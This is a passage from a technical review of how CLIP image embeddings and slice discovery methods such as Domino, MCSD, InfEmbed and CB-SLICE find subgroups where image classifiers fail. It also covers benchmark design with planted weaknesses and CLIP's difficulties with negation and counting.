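Mistretta and colleagues argue that CLIP's image distances are unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment, because training never compares images directly with each other. They reason that two items at the same distance from a third can be close together or far apart. For example, two images might each have a cosine of 0.30 with the caption "a dog", an angle of about 73 degrees. The images could be identical, with a cosine of 1 between them, or lie on opposite sides of the caption, with a cosine of −0.82.

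*IsoCLIP* (2026) supports this view by looking at the gradient, which determines how a training step changes an embedding. In simplified form, for an image vector x and a caption embedding t of length 1, the gradient of their cosine is

(t − cos(x, t) · x/‖x‖) / ‖x‖.

It contains the caption and the image itself, but no other image. Other images can still have an indirect effect. They compete for the same captions in the batch, and they pass through the same encoder, so a change that helps one image may also move the others.

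To test the argument, Mistretta and colleagues used a method called textual inversion to turn image-to-image searches into text-to-image searches. They added an invented word to the phrase "a photo of". Keeping CLIP itself fixed, they adjusted the numbers representing that word over 150 steps to bring the phrase's embedding closer to the query image's. They then searched for similar images using the phrase's embedding instead of the image's.

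They scored the searches by mean average precision, which is 100 if every search lists all images of the right class before any others. Across 15 datasets, inversion raised the average score from 39.2 to 41.2 for a small CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one. The larger model's score rose from 43.3 to 50.5 on photographs of cars but fell from 59.0 to 56.3 on satellite images. Inversion uses only the image's own embedding, so it can't have added information to the query.

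They also checked whether the inverted embeddings were better in general. Using them to classify images by comparison with class names lowered the small model's accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%. These results all fit their explanation, since inversion helped when it turned an image-image comparison into a text-image one and hurt when it turned a text-image comparison into a text-text one. Also consistent with it, inversion barely changed the average for SLIP (35.1 to 35.3), a model whose training adds a loss that pulls together two altered copies of the same photograph.

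### The argument from text anchors

Herzog and Wang object that an image has to fit many texts, not just one. In two dimensions, suppose the text "cat" points along 0 degrees and an image has a cosine of 0.50 with it. The image could lie at 60 degrees or at −60 degrees. A second text at 90 degrees settles the matter, because a cosine of 0.87 with that text is possible only at 60 degrees. In a space with d dimensions, d texts can do the same. If the rows of a matrix T are the text embeddings and s lists an image's cosines with them, then

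s = Tx, so x = T⁻¹s.

Once the position x of every image is known, so are the distances between all the images.

The calculation assumes that T has an inverse. Herzog and Wang treat d different texts as enough, but three different arrows lying in one plane can't fix a position in three dimensions. This is a minor problem in practice, because a large dataset offers many texts. The need for exact cosines is a bigger problem. If the two texts in the example were only 10 degrees apart, an error of 0.01 in one cosine would shift the calculated position by almost 0.06. CLIP's text embeddings lie in a narrow region, so such magnified errors are a real possibility.

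The texts also move during training, so they aren't fixed anchors, as Herzog and Wang acknowledge. Their appendix therefore gives a proof that doesn't need fixed anchors. It derives the distances between the images from the complete table of image-text cosines and the fact that every embedding has length 1. For 512 dimensions, this requires solving for 131,328 unknowns, with one equation from each image. CLIP's 400 million training images provide more than enough equations, as long as the images are varied.

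The proof shows that image distances can't change while every image-text cosine stays exactly the same. But training doesn't fix those cosines exactly, since the loss depends only on the differences between them. Two images can also be far apart in a direction where the texts hardly vary and still have nearly the same cosine with every text, so training does little to change the distance between them. Image distances therefore keep some of the freedom that Mistretta and colleagues describe, though in a weaker form. Even if training fully determined the distances, they would reflect the differences between images that captions describe, which may not be the ones a developer cares about.

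### Cats, dogs and ambiguous searches

The experimental evidence can also be read another way. Mistretta and colleagues tested CLIP on an easy collection of cat and dog photographs, after removing those that it ranked wrongly in text searches. Searching with the word "dog" was therefore perfect, but searching with a dog photograph scored only 83.1. Herzog and Wang repeated the test without this filtering, using a slightly stronger CLIP model as well as DINOv2 and DINOv3, two encoders trained only on images. The DINO encoders' training does compare images with images, so a missing image-image loss can't explain their mistakes.

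| Encoder | Search with text | Search with an image | Classification from one example per class | Classification from 16 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 87.1 | 84.2 | 99.7 |
| DINOv2 | – | 81.8 | 76.2 | 97.3 |
| DINOv3 | – | 84.3 | 80.2 | 97.8 |

All three encoders had trouble with single images, though CLIP had the least. Herzog and Wang attribute this to ambiguity in the query. A photograph of a black dog on a sofa might be a request for dogs, black animals or sofas, and a black cat on a sofa would fit two of the three. The word "dog" removes the ambiguity, and sixteen examples of each class remove most of it, because the examples mainly share the animal. CLIP's score of 99.7 with sixteen examples shows that its image embeddings separate cats from dogs, even though the plain distance between two images often doesn't.

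They explain the success of textual inversion in the same way. Fitting an image into a single invented word probably discards everything but its main object, which is usually what the dataset's labels record. To test this, they still compared images with images, but only along directions that distinguish objects. They embedded the phrase "a photo of" with each ImageNet class name and kept the directions in which these texts varied most, half as many as the embedding has dimensions. They then projected every image embedding onto those directions, which removes everything else from it. The table gives the average retrieval scores over 13 datasets.

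| Encoder | Original image embeddings | Textual inversion | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP, large | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |

Projection did better than inversion for every encoder, so image-to-image comparison can work well without turning images into text. Projection helped SigLIP 2 about as much as SigLIP (5.8 points against 5.6), although SigLIP 2's training includes image-only tasks. This weakens the claim that missing image-image training causes the problem. But projection keeps the directions in which texts vary, where training constrains the images most strongly, so its success also fits the view that distances in the remaining directions are less reliable.

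Two results are harder to explain by ambiguity. If inversion works by reducing an image to its main object, it should have helped SLIP too, but it didn't. SLIP was weak on many of these datasets, which may have left little to improve. The second result is on photographs of Oxford landmarks, where the task is to find the same building. Herzog and Wang consider this task unambiguous, yet the large CLIP model scored 57.1 and DINOv3 scored 91.4. The two models also differ in their training data, so CLIP's lack of an image-image loss may not be the reason. Still, CLIP's distances are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same building.

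Herzog and Wang accept that their experiments don't disprove misalignment, but show that searches with mixed results are not evidence of it, because encoders without the supposed defect have similar results. Both sides suggest a similar caution for building subgroups, which is that CLIP's image distances contain useful information, but we can't tell from a small distance in what respect two images are alike.

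### One collection, many groupings

The same ambiguity affects a whole dataset. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs each of dogs indoors, dogs outdoors, cats indoors and cats outdoors. A classifier is right on 95% of the outdoor photographs and 65% of the indoor ones, whichever animal they show. If k-means divides the collection into two clusters by animal, accuracy is 80% in both, and the clusters don't reveal the weakness on indoor photographs. Dividing it by setting gives one cluster at 95% and one at 65%. Both divisions make sense, but k-means produces the one that matches the larger difference in the embeddings, whether or not that difference explains the errors.

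Asking for four clusters might reveal the indoor photographs, but the two extra clusters might instead separate large dogs from small ones. Methods such as Domino address this by adding the debugged model's predictions to the clustering. Another option is to make the comparison focus on what the developer has in mind.

Projection is one way to do this, but the directions have to suit the task. Herzog and Wang tried their object directions on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, to search for images with the same weather or time of day. Projection lowered retrieval scores by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 for time of day, and captions generated from the projected embeddings left out that it was night. A developer debugging a night-driving problem would have removed part of the evidence. Directions derived from phrases about light and weather could in principle help, but the developer would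 first need to suspect that light or weather was the problem.

### Grouping by a stated criterion

*Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (2023) lets the developer state the criterion in words. Its method, IC|TC, uses a multimodal model to describe each image according to that criterion. For "location", for example, the description focuses on where the scene takes place. A language model then turns the descriptions into a chosen number of named clusters and assigns the images to them.

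One experiment used 700 photographs of people with seven kinds of musical instrument. With "musical instrument" as the criterion and seven clusters, IC|TC matched the correct labels for 96.4% of the photographs. When asked for two clusters, it divided the instruments into brass and strings with 97.7% accuracy, without being told to use those families. With "location" as the criterion, it sorted the same photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes with 91.4% accuracy. A single run of an ordinary clustering algorithm could have produced at most one of these two-way divisions.

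IC|TC has a different weakness from CLIP clustering. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) points out that IC|TC clusters text, because it doesn't return to the images after describing them. It can't separate two species of bird that receive similar descriptions, however different they look. The paper's own method also starts from a criterion, but it revises its list of concepts over several rounds to find ones that divide the images better.

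As with text queries, the developer must also know what to ask for.

### Finding the criteria automatically

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*. Their system, X-Cluster, captions every image and gives all the captions to a language model, which proposes ways to group the collection. For everyday photographs, it might suggest grouping by activity, location, mood or time of day. It then merges overlapping proposals and drops irrelevant ones.

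For each criterion, X-Cluster describes the images again, focusing on that criterion. The language model gives each description a provisional name, organises the names into broad, medium and fine categories, and then assigns every image to one category at each level. A restaurant scene could be "indoor" at the broad level, "commercial space" at the medium level and "restaurant" at the fine level. Each image also belongs to a cluster under every other criterion.

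To test whether X-Cluster finds sensible criteria, Liu and colleagues had people list valid ways to group the images in several collections. People listed 17 criteria for a set of COCO photographs, and X-Cluster found 11 of them. Given only one image, it found four. It also did better with captions than with CLIP-assigned tags or grids of 64 images, probably because captions gave more context than tags and the grids lost visual detail. Because it missed six of the COCO criteria, a developer can't treat its proposals as complete.

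The resulting clusters were about as accurate as IC|TC's. Averaged over six collections, X-Cluster matched 61.8% of the labels and IC|TC matched 62.0%, even though IC|TC received the correct criteria and number of clusters in advance. But X-Cluster also had an advantage, because Liu and colleagues compared its three levels of detail with the correct labels and counted only the best one. In ordinary use, there would be no labels to use in choosing a level.

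They also used the system to look for biases in image generators. From 1,800 generated portraits of people in nine occupations, it proposed ten criteria, including some beyond the familiar gender and race. Under "hair colour", one generator tended to give chief executives grey hair and another dark hair. The 54 participants in a study agreed with the system about the direction of a bias 72.3% of the time. The system can suggest possible biases that nobody had specified, which is encouraging for debugging.

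X-Cluster doesn't use the errors of the model being debugged, so the developer still has to measure accuracy within each group. Ten criteria with ten groups each would give 100 groups to check, and the model's accuracy would look low in some of them by chance. The ten criteria would also require ten new descriptions of every image, or 100,000 descriptions for a collection of 10,000 images.

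## How often do the subgroups match known weaknesses?

A developer debugging a real model has no complete list of its weaknesses, and so can't tell how many the search has missed. Researchers therefore test slice discovery methods on weaknesses they have planted.

### Planting a weakness

To evaluate Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues started with datasets that have more labels than a classifier needs, such as CelebA, which lists 40 attributes for each celebrity portrait, or ImageNet, which divides its classes into subclasses. They chose one label for the classifier to predict and another to define the slice, then selected or altered the training data so that the classifier would probably fail on that slice.

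For a rare slice, they cut a subclass down to 1–10% of its class. For a noisy-label slice, they gave 1–30% of a subclass the wrong label. For a correlation slice, they chose images so that the label and some other attribute correlated at 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose half of 1,000 portraits show neckties and half show glasses. At a correlation of 0.8, 450 portraits show both, 450 show neither, and the slice is the remaining 100, of which 50 show only a necktie and 50 show only glasses.

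A test was kept only if a classifier trained on its dataset had accuracy at least ten points lower on the slice than elsewhere. This left 1,235 tests: 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with EEG recordings. Correlation slices account for 706 of the tests, or 57%, so they strongly influence any overall figure.

A trained classifier may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and finding one of those doesn't count as a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests with simulated models. For photographs, a program generated predictions that were right about 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it. The errors outside the slice were random, so there was probably no other weakness.

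### What precision-at-10 measures

A slice discovery method ranks the images in each slice by how strongly they belong to it. Precision-at-10 is the share of the ten top-ranked images that belong to the planted slice:

precision-at-10 = (planted-slice members among the top ten) / 10.

Since a method returns several slices, the test matches each planted slice with the discovered slice that scores highest. If a dataset has two planted slices and their best matches score 0.9 and 0.5, the method's score is their average, 0.7.

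Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of the planted slice the method found. If the planted slice has 400 images and a discovered slice contains only 12 of them, the score can still be 1.0. It also leaves out every image ranked below tenth in the discovered slice. Konforti and colleagues measured what share of the whole discovered slice belonged to the planted one. In their test of Domino on an ordinary Waterbirds classifier, precision-at-10 was 0.53, but the share for the whole slice was 0.05. A developer who looked only at the top images would have had a fair idea of the problem, but accuracy measured on the whole slice would have mostly reflected images from outside the planted slice.

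The score that a method could get by chance also depends on the size of the slice. In the example with neckties and glasses, the slice of mismatched portraits makes up 10% of the data, and the best of five random groups of ten would score about 0.2 on average. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the slice would make up 40% of the data, and the best random group would score nearly 0.6. A score of 0.6 is therefore impressive only if the slice is small.

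### Domino's results

Eyuboglu and colleagues count a planted slice as identified if a large enough share of at least one discovered slice belongs to it. By this standard, Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Every test contained a weakness, and Domino missed almost two-thirds of them. If Domino finds nothing wrong with a model, this is therefore weak evidence that the model has no systematic failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

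Rare slices were generally harder to find than the other two kinds, probably because they have few members. Weakly planted slices were also hard to find. Scores were often higher with simulated models than with trained ones, partly because the trained classifiers had other weaknesses that the search could find instead, and partly because their accuracy dropped less on the planted slices.

Eyuboglu and colleagues gave several clustering methods the same CLIP embeddings to test how much the choice of algorithm mattered. Domino's error-aware clustering scored 0.639 on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next best method. So a good encoder is not enough if the clustering takes little account of the model's errors.

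### A confusion matrix can win

On correlation slices, a much simpler method did better than Domino. It divides the images into the cells of the confusion matrix, such as false positives and false negatives, and returns each cell as a slice. It doesn't use embeddings.

The 1,000 portraits show why. Suppose the classifier is wrong on half of the 100 mismatched portraits and on 2% of the other 900. It then makes 68 errors, 50 of them in the planted slice. Ten errors picked at random would score about 0.74 on average, because the shortcut causes most of the errors.

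Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. This is a sensible first step, since it takes almost no effort. But the developer still has to look through the false positives to find out that glasses are the problem, and slice discovery is meant to replace that slow manual work. The result also shows a weakness in precision-at-10, which is supposed to be high for coherent slices but can also be high for a plain list of mistakes.

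### Which encoder finds the errors?

Eyuboglu and colleagues also changed Domino's encoder while keeping its clustering the same. The table shows the average precision-at-10 with simulated models. BiT is an image encoder trained without text, and ConVIRT is a predecessor of CLIP that learns from X-rays and their reports.

| Data | Encoder trained with text | Encoder trained without text |
|---|---|---|
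| Photographs | CLIP: 0.570 | BiT: about 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT: 0.765 | BiT: 0.695 |
| EEG recordings | EEG-CLIP: 0.697 | Seizure classifier: 0.532 |

CLIP scored 9 points higher than BiT on photographs and 23 points higher than a network with random weights. The random network still scored about 0.34, which is a better baseline for these scores than zero.

With trained classifiers, CLIP lost its advantage over BiT. The two did equally well on photographs, and both beat the classifier's own activations (the numbers in its last layer before the decision) by nearly 15 points. CLIP may have done better on simulated errors because they follow human labels exactly, and an encoder trained on captions may represent such labels especially well. A real classifier's errors also depend on what the images look like, which BiT may represent as well as CLIP does.

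The classifier's own activations were much more competitive on correlation slices. If a necktie detector relies on glasses, its activations have to represent glasses, so the slice shows up in them. The activations are less likely to represent a rare subclass that the classifier never learned to distinguish. On X-rays, the classifier's activations were also competitive on correlation slices and did worst on rare and noisy-label slices.

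Jain and colleagues compared encoders on a classifier that was meant to tell old faces from young ones but had learned to rely on sex. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that their method flagged as likely errors. Results were only slightly worse when they replaced CLIP with Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet without captions. Using the debugged model's own features gave results similar to ranking the images by the model's confidence. A failure detector trained on those features also predicted that the model was right about every training image, even in the groups where it usually failed, because the model had fitted its training data perfectly.

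These comparisons don't isolate the effect of text. CLIP and BiT were trained on different data, so captions may not explain the 9-point difference. The X-ray comparison is less controlled still, because ConVIRT was trained on X-rays from the same hospital collection as the tests (though from different patients), while BiT was trained on ordinary photographs. ConVIRT's 7-point lead may come simply from training on X-rays. The EEG encoders are a closer match, since both were trained on EEG recordings, but there were only 30 tests and the 95% confidence intervals (0.605 to 0.784 and 0.459 to 0.608) just overlap.

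### Manifold compactness

Later researchers have used Domino's tests to compare newer methods. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) used 886 of these tests from the public dcbench collection. They object that such tests can only measure how well a method finds weaknesses that somebody has labelled, and they propose a measure of coherence that needs no slice labels.

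The measure starts by linking every image to its k nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. The compactness of a slice S is the average number of these neighbours that are also in the slice:

compactness(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_i Σ_j q_ij,

where both sums run over the images in S, |S| is their number, and q_ij is 1 if image j is among the k nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. If each image has ten neighbours and on average six of them are in the slice, its compactness is 6. The whole dataset would score k, the maximum, because no neighbour can be outside it. Compactness is therefore useful only for comparing groups of equal size, which is how Yu and colleagues use it.

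In a test on samples of 150 portraits, compactness rose as the groups became more specific, from 0.07 for the whole dataset to 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, which measures how far the embeddings spread around their mean, was less consistent. It should fall as a group becomes more specific, but it was higher for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2).

Their method, MCSD, looks for a slice that has both high loss and high compactness. It gives each image a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

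Σ_i w_i l_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij,

where l_i is the debugged model's loss on image i and λ sets how much compactness counts. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. Because each link to another selected image raises the total, the slice can include an image that the model got right if it has enough selected neighbours. To find a second slice, the developer removes the first and runs the method again.

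The table gives precision-at-10 as a percentage, with compactness in brackets. The Spotlight method searches an embedding space for a region where the model's loss is high.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 (6.22) | 61.1 (7.81) | 60.6 (8.71) |
| Domino | 36.2 (4.14) | 52.5 (4.06) | 51.7 (5.53) |
| Spotlight | 32.3 (4.78) | 28.7 (2.67) | 43.2 (4.20) |
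| PlaneSpot | 26.1 (2.93) | 18.1 (1.59) | 29.4 (3.30) |

MCSD's lead in compactness was expected, since it optimises compactness directly. Its lead in precision is better evidence because its objective doesn't use the planted labels. Yu and colleagues also report average precision, which covers more of the ranking than the top ten. MCSD still came first, but its score on noisy-label slices fell from 60.6 to 38.4, so precision in the top ten overstated how pure those slices were.

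The two measures rank the methods almost identically, apart from Domino and Spotlight on correlation slices. This supports using compactness when there are no labels, but doing so assumes that neighbours in CLIP's space have something meaningful in common. The *Star Wars* memes were presumably close neighbours, but people used them to express different things.

MCSD also works on models that don't classify, because it needs only a loss for each image. Zhang and colleagues note in their GH-ESD paper that existing benchmarks mostly test whole-image classification and simple shortcuts, so there is little to score such models against. Yu and colleagues therefore looked at images sampled from MCSD's slices for an object detector on driving scenes, and all of them were taken at night. The detector's average precision for pedestrians, a measure of how well it finds them, was 53.8% in the slice and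 71.4% overall.

### Does an outside model show why the debugged model failed?

Konforti and colleagues object that CLIP may separate the failures by something the debugged model doesn't use. For example, if a bird classifier confuses birds of a certain size, but CLIP mainly separates birds on lakes from birds in forests, the discovered slice may be "birds on lakes". The classifier's accuracy on that slice may really be low, but new photographs of birds on lakes might not help.

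Several methods, including GEORGE and Spotlight, avoid this by using the debugged model's own features. They are therefore limited to what that model represents. Results with a classifier's own activations suggest that this can be a disadvantage, especially for rare slices.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, use the inside of the model differently. They define a coherent slice as one whose errors have the same cause, and they look for the cause in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image z would rise if somebody removed a training image z′ and retrained the model:

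influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss on an image changes with each of the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influence is positive if the training image helps and negative if it hurts. InfEmbed gives each image a vector of about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence. It then groups the test images by running k-means on these vectors.

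If we consider only the model's last layer and ignore H, two images tend to end up together when this product is high:

(x · x′) × ((y − p) · (y′ − p′)),

where x is an image's features, y its true label written as a list of zeros and a one, and p the predicted probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a cat a 20% chance of being a cat and an 80% chance of being a dog. Then y − p is (0.8, −0.8). With another cat mistaken for a dog in the same way, the second factor is 1.28. With a dog equally mistaken for a cat, it is −1.28, and with a cat that the model recognises with 95% confidence, it is 0.08. InfEmbed therefore separates different kinds of error without a setting like Domino's γ.

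InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons on Domino's tests with trained models. For photographs, InfEmbed's precision-at-10 was 0.65 against Domino's 0.40 on rare slices, 0.55 against 0.45 on correlation slices, and 0.67 against 0.60 on noisy-label slices. Domino did better only on noisy-label slices in EEG recordings, where it scored 0.90 and InfEmbed 0.81. We can't use these figures to rank InfEmbed against MCSD, because Domino scored 0.40 on rare slices here and 52.5% in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

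The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran a second test, SpotCheck, on artificial images in which the model has to detect a square. PlaneSpot found 85% of the planted weaknesses and Domino found 64%, although Domino did better on dcbench. InfEmbed found 91%, but 15% of its reported weaknesses were false, compared with 7% for each of the other two.

Wang and colleagues also describe a slice of frequent errors that InfEmbed found on ImageNet, which contained both vine snakes and analog clocks. They searched for the training images with the most harmful influence on the slice, and the top four all contained a clock hand. The model had apparently treated the thin shapes of clock hands and snakes as similar. An outside encoder such as CLIP would probably miss this slice, because it is unlikely to place snakes near clocks. But a person who saw only the slice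 wouldn't recognise a theme either, so errors with the same cause don't always form a group that people find coherent.

### What access does the developer have?

The main reply to the objection is that Domino needs nothing from the debugged model except its predictions, so it also works on a commercial model that a developer can use only through an API. InfEmbed needs the model's parameters and its training data. Even with both, the developer has to work out which feature of the harmful training images matters, and the held-out images must include the kind of error in question.

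Outside encoders must represent the data well. Wang and colleagues ask what a developer should do with audio, or with images very different from CLIP's training images. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed 89,651 pairs of X-rays and reports to train MIMIC-CLIP, and many developers have no comparable dataset.

The reply also doesn't address causes, because a method can find most members of a planted slice in CLIP's space without showing why the model fails on them. Finding the slice may be enough for a developer who wants to know where the model is unreliable, but repairing the model requires further evidence, such as Olesen and colleagues' comparison with equal numbers of chest drains.

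### CB-SLICE: errors in named concepts

Konforti and colleagues avoid the gap between the model and its explanation by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Any error in the class must therefore come from a wrong concept or from how the model combines the concepts.

For misclassified images, the CB-SLICE method sets each predicted concept to present or absent and measures how much the class prediction shifts. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and clusters the images into slices by the model's scores for those concepts. To name a slice, it changes the concepts again and picks those that most affect whether an image belongs to the slice.

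The tests used four datasets, each with two planted or known slices. In Waterbirds, the slices are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In CelebA, where the model predicts sex, they are blond men and women with heavy makeup. In MetaShift, they are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits, and some pairs are rare or usually coloured red. HiBug2 tags the images first, then looks for combinations of tags with many errors. All the methods analysed the same concept bottleneck models. In each cell, the first number is precision-at-10 and the second is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known slice.

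| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| CelebA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

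The k-means scores confirm that plain clusters isolate errors poorly. CB-SLICE did best almost everywhere, but it had two advantages. It clusters only misclassified images, so correctly classified ones don't dilute its slices as they do Domino's. More importantly, its model was trained on labels for the attributes that define the slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and blond hair in CelebA. A developer with such labels could also find these weaknesses by measuring accuracy for each combination of attributes. The test therefore doesn't show how well CB-SLICE would find a weakness involving a concept missing from its list, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a complete list.

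CB-SLICE also can't analyse ordinary classifiers. For those, Domino had the highest precision-at-10 on three of the four datasets (0.53 on Waterbirds, 0.61 on CelebA and 0.75 on MetaShift), though HiBug2 nearly matched it on CelebA with 0.60. The comparison didn't include MCSD or InfEmbed.

A concept model's main advantage is its explanations. In Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a slice of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a description that mentioned only the water background would have left out part of the cause.

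### Evidence from chest X-rays

Medical studies provide some evidence on weaknesses that nobody planted. Olesen and colleagues used the classifier's own features and found both the known problem with chest drains and the suspected one with heart monitor cables. Among patients with atelectasis, cables appeared in 99% of the sample from the best group and 50% of the sample from the worst. The pattern was reversed among patients without atelectasis, as we would expect if the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease. These results also fit the finding that a classifier's own activations work fairly well for correlation slices, because a model that relies on cables has to represent them.

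Methods that used the general CLIP model have found broader differences in how hospitals took the images. Jain and colleagues' method, for example, flagged front-to-back X-rays, and the images it ranked as hardest were blurrier and darker. Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to a classifier that separates healthy from ill patients in CheXpert. For healthy patients, accuracy was 63.3% in the discovered slice and 91.0% overall, and the sampled images were all side views. For ill patients, accuracy was 31.5% in the slice and 45.5% overall, and the sampled images were all frontal views.

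These patterns are easy to see, which may be why an encoder trained on web images was good enough. We can't tell from them whether it would also separate X-rays by a small tube or cable. Such studies also can't show what a method missed, since there is no list of the classifier's real weaknesses. To create a known weakness, Wang and colleagues used real X-rays of hands. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one age group and left the test images unchanged. For each mark, InfEmbed's worst slice consisted mainly of that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training images carried the mark.

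### What language adds

Training on text seems to add little when grouping photographs. CLIP's lead over BiT appeared only with simulated models, Inception did almost as well as CLIP on faces, and InfEmbed beat Domino without using text. Text may help more with specialised data such as EEG recordings, where a doctor's report can describe a pattern that the seizure label doesn't cover, but the evidence comes from few tests.

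BiT and Inception can't name a group of images, because they have no text encoder to match it with a phrase. Jain and colleagues chose CLIP partly for this reason. In one test, they made one of five subclasses rare in each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption for the rare subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes, although there were only five captions to choose from each time.

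A developer can use different models to group the images and to name the groups. For example, they can group X-rays by the classifier's own features, or photographs by BiT's, and then use CLIP or a captioning model to name each group. The name will then describe what the second model detects in the images, which may differ from what they were grouped by.

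## Where does the meaning of a subgroup break down?

Most of the weaknesses that researchers planted in photographs involved things a caption would readily mention, such as glasses or a type of animal. Real weaknesses can be harder to describe, as when a model fails because an object is missing, appears many times, or takes up a small corner of the picture. CLIP's embeddings represent these conditions poorly, but the images in the resulting subgroup may still look alike, so the problem is easy to overlook.

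### Absence

*VibE* reports that its CLIP-based search handles phrases such as "not wearing hat" poorly, but gives no figures. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. They had CLIP choose among four descriptions of each photograph, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named things in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something missing ("This image does not include a cat").

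CLIP appears to largely ignore the word "not". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested five sizes of CLIP with captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Each photograph came with four such captions, three of which were wrong because they denied something true of the object. An encoder that ignored "not" would therefore score one of those three highest. The five models chose the right caption between 11.5% and 13.2% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

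Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to the captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B describe an absence that can be seen in the image, while 3.2% contain the word "black". More data of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help, and in their tests larger models and datasets improved results only slightly.

CLIP's text encoder does represent the negation, though. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the encoder's internal features that distinguished ordinary captions from negated ones with at least 99% accuracy. Detecting that a caption contains a negation is easier than working out what it negates, but the signal was still useful. When they shifted the features of short queries in the "negated" direction, the share of top-ranked images that fitted the query,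 as judged by a multimodal model, rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. This was slightly better than a version of CLIP trained further on 12 million examples (53.1%), but nearly half the top results were still wrong.

A search for "collapsed lung without a chest drain" may therefore return many patients with drains. The images would form a plausible group of collapsed lungs, but the classifier's accuracy on them would hide the weakness the developer was looking for. Medical encoders don't necessarily solve this problem. When Alhamoud and colleagues added negation to questions about chest X-rays, the scores of two medical models fell by 15.8% and 33.2%.

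Avoiding negation in the query is safer. A developer can first select the images of collapsed lungs, then search among them for "chest drain" and look at the lowest-ranked results. The first step matters because the images least similar to "hat" in a mixed collection may show aeroplanes rather than bareheaded people.

Newer encoders still have the problem. Alhamoud and colleagues found that SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better than CLIP. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 encoders, including SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, on pairs of images that differed in one respect. In some pairs, one image lacked an object and its caption said so. These pairs were in one of the categories where the encoders' failures were concentrated.

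Further training helps somewhat, but *Not Just What's There* (2026) warns that it can overwrite what CLIP already does well. The gains can also be small. In *HANCLIP* (2026), one model ranked the correct image first for 46.29% of negated queries, up from 43.75%. Such scores probably understate what the models can do, because the benchmark counts only one image as correct. Sammani and colleagues point out that many other photographs may also show a kitchen with nobody in it, for example. *SpaceVLM* (2025) argues that no amount of training will let a single vector represent a negation. Images without hats include beaches, aeroplanes and most faces, and it is hard to see how one vector could be close to all of them.

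### Number

*VibE* mentions the same difficulty with "two bananas". CLIP captures some information about number. Kamath and colleagues tested CLIP models on choosing between nine captions, one for each count from 2 to 10, and the models were right 43% to 64% of the time, depending on their size. Guessing would score 11%, and people had no difficulty with the task. However, the photographs came from LAION, so many of them were probably in the models' training data with captions that gave the number.

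Captions are again part of the explanation, since someone who photographs six cats may write "a group of cats". Kamath and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of LAION-2B's captions give an object count that can be checked against the picture. *CountVideoBench* (2026) reports that CLIP's answers concentrate on a few common numbers, whatever the objects are, and predicts the same weakness in SigLIP and other encoders that learned from image-text pairs. Changes of number were also among the edits that the encoders in *CompoSET* handled badly.

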